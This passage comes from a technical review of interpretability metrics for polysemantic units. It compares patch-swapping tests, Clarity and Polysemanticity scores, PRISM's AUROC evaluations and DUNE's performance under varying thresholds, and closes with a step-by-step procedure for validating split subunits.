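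The index is also not very stable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of channels correlated with the original at only about 0.42. When they changed the text encoder, the new D scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.21. Correlations this low make it hard to trust the index for any particular channel, although Gupta and Kumar describe the rankings as robust to reasonable changes in the settings. The index seems more useful for finding channels to examine, such as channel 1680, whose patches divide about evenly between upright, column-like structures and foliage.

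### Swapping patches

To test for a causal effect, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring channels from the last stage and, for each channel, replaced the image patch that activated it most. Replacing it with a patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range. Patches from the channel's other cluster and from unrelated channels lowered it. Putting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position, and changing another region didn't reproduce the increase.

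This is the only experiment of its kind among these attempts, and it shows that the content of the patch matters. But the drop for the other cluster is strange, because those patches are also among the channel's 50 strongest and a polysemantic channel should respond to them too. The four-input unit, for example, would stay at 6 if a cauliflower replaced the clock. Gupta and Kumar take the drop as evidence that the channel is tuned to one particular cluster, which doesn't fit well with the claim that it responds to both. Perhaps the surroundings matter, and a clock patch fits better than a cauliflower patch into a photograph that used to contain a clock. If so, a better fit may also explain part of the increase for same-cluster patches. Pasting both kinds of patch onto a plain background would help to separate the effect of a patch's content from the effect of its fit.

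Gupta and Kumar ran their experiment on unsplit channels, but it would also suit subunits well. Replacing a clock with a cauliflower should turn the clock subunit off and the cauliflower subunit on, while the sum of their activations stays about the same.

### Clarity and Polysemanticity

Two simpler scores, Clarity and Polysemanticity, come from SemanticLens, a framework for inspecting large models that Dreyer and other colleagues published in 2025. Bağcı and colleagues adapted both for DUNE, using CLIP embeddings of the 30 images that activate each unit most. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between these embeddings. For Polysemanticity, they divide the embeddings into two clusters with k-means and subtract the similarity of the two centres from 1, so a lower value is better.

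In the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, DUNE raised Clarity from 59.9 to 68.0, the highest value of any method. It lowered Polysemanticity from 23.5 to 15.1, about the same as the Matching Pursuit autoencoder's 15.0. The differences in Clarity look small, probably because even unrelated images tend to be fairly similar in CLIP's space, which narrows the usable range.

Both scores use only the images that activate a unit most strongly, and they don't always agree with other checks of whether a unit responds to one concept. The model judges preferred Semi-NMF on this layer, but its Clarity was only 55.9, lower than that of the original units. This may be because the judges were told to count any shared colour, texture or shape as a concept, while CLIP is more sensitive to objects. A unit that responds to triangles could then do well with the judges and badly on Clarity.

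### Testing several descriptions of one unit

All of these scores reduce a unit to one or two numbers. PRISM, which sorts the texts that a language model's neuron responds to into five groups and describes each group, lets us test each description separately. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, a language model writes ten new texts that fit a description, and the AUROC compares the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. This tests whether the concept activates the neuron, using texts that were not used to find the concept.

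For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, and the average across all five was 0.65. An earlier method that gives each neuron one description reached 0.64. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best description averaged 0.71, and the average across all five was 0.52, hardly better than chance. Many of the descriptions may therefore not match anything that activates the neuron.

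The best-of-five figure also has an unfair advantage over methods with a single description. With ten matching texts and 1,000 random ones, a useless description has an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of five independent useless descriptions would therefore average about 0.61. The results for neurons in both models are clearly above that, but those for sparse autoencoder features in two other models are below it, at 0.57 and 0.54. The printed formula may contribute to these low scores because it counts a tie as a failure. Sparse features are often exactly zero on both the matching and the random text, so ties would lower their scores.

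Two of the controls are worth copying. Randomly reassigning the descriptions brought the AUROC close to chance, so the test depends on having the right description. Descriptions based on the weaker activations within the sample of strong ones scored worse than those based on the top quarter, so a description that fits a neuron's peak may not fit the rest of its range.

PRISM also gives each neuron a polysemanticity score, which is the average similarity between its five descriptions. A lower score means the neuron is more polysemantic, the reverse of the measures above. In a small study with seven people and eight examples, the human ratings mostly agreed with the scores. For one mixed GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and the score was 0.38. Unlike Gupta and Kumar's index, the score didn't change consistently with depth.

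### DUNE in two small language models

The results for language models show how much the choice of test can matter. Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to two MLP layers of Gemma 3 270M and one of Qwen3 0.6B, and its recovery was exact in all three. They compared it with autoencoders with about 25 times as many features as the layer had units and, for Gemma, also with published autoencoders and transcoders of a similar size.

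Four tests check whether a unit responds to one concept. In AutoInterp, a language model writes an explanation of the unit and uses it to predict which new texts activate the unit. Simulation tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly the unit activates. In Intruder, a model is given five passages, four of which activate the unit, and has to find the one that doesn't. Embedding tests whether a separate text encoder can tell passages that activate the unit from others. The table gives results for layer 16 of Gemma under the standard protocols.

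| Units tested | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 80.2 | 28.4 | 83.0 | 6.4 |
| Published transcoder (small) | 80.7 | 32.3 | 84.7 | 4.7 |

DUNE scored highest only on Simulation. Its Intruder score is especially weak, given that random guessing among five passages would score 20%. Splitting the units improved predictions made from explanations but hardly helped a judge find the odd passage.

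In the other Gemma layer, at least one autoencoder or transcoder beat DUNE on every test. In Qwen, autoencoders led on AutoInterp, Intruder and Simulation. DUNE's Embedding score of 68.5 was well above the autoencoders' scores of about 58 to 60, but slightly below the original units' 69.8.

### Why the threshold changes the ranking

The standard AutoInterp test counts a feature as active when it exceeds 1% of its highest observed activation. When Bağcı and colleagues raised this threshold to 25%, DUNE's score on layer 16 of Gemma rose from 75.9 to 85.5, the highest of any method at that threshold.

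For example, the clock subunit has an activation of 6 on the clear clock. If that is its maximum, a 1% threshold is 0.06. An image with only the shared texture, at an activation of 1, gives the subunit an activation of 0.5, so the image counts as active. Someone using the explanation "digits" to predict whether the subunit is active would get this image wrong. With a 25% threshold, which is 1.5, the image counts as inactive and the same prediction is correct.

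DUNE's subunits are rarely at zero, so a 1% threshold counts many of their weak activations as real responses. Autoencoders gain less from a higher threshold because most of their features are already at zero on any given input. The standard Intruder and Embedding tests also suit DUNE poorly because they need comparison passages on which the subunit is exactly zero. With a 75% threshold, DUNE's Intruder score rose to 38.3, still below BatchTopK's 42.6. A higher threshold also raised DUNE's Embedding score from 69.5 to 77.3, but the best methods still scored higher.

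A higher threshold tests whether an explanation fits the strong responses, which is often what people want to know. But it leaves out the weak activations, which still reach the next layer, so neither threshold is simply correct. The threshold also changes which features are tested, so part of DUNE's improvement might come from testing different subunits. It would be best to report several thresholds, as Bağcı and colleagues do, and to choose the main one before seeing the results.

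A unit can have a high AutoInterp score and still respond to several concepts. Before the split, neuron 543 in the same layer scored 0.93 with the explanation "mathematical limits and infinity", but the passages that activated it included one about a chicken and waffle restaurant and another about a no-fly list. DUNE divided the neuron into 24 subunits. Bağcı and colleagues describe six of them, including one for mathematical notation, one for sports statistics and one for copyright notices.

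### A procedure for a newly split unit

After splitting a unit, a researcher could test the subunits in the following order. The early steps take little effort, and a subunit that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

1. Use held-out inputs. Set some images aside before clustering, find the ones that activate each subunit most, and ask people who don't know how the split was made what those images share. Write the answer down, because the later steps test that particular concept.

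2. Look at weak activations. Sample images from the subunit's whole range and count how many show the concept. A weaker response to something else, like the clock subunit's response to wheels in the DUNE example, might never appear among the strongest images, but it would appear here. Then collect new examples of the concept, including unusual ones such as clocks without digits, and check whether they activate the subunit more than random images do.

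3. Compare with a random split. Divide the unit's weights at random into the same number of subunits, repeat this perhaps 20 times, and apply the same measurements. Real subunits that score no better than random ones give no reason to believe in the grouping.

4. Try images with both concepts. Adding a cauliflower to a clock image should leave the clock subunit unchanged, as it does in the four-input example. If it lowers the clock subunit, the subunit also responds to the absence of cauliflowers. This may well happen with Hesse and colleagues' copies of channel 1660, which were negative on average for the wrong class.

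5. Intervene on the image. Paint out the digits on a clock and, as a control, an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph. Then add digits to a photograph without a clock. If the clock subunit falls in the first case, stays the same in the control and rises in the last, it responds to digits, and should be called a digit subunit.
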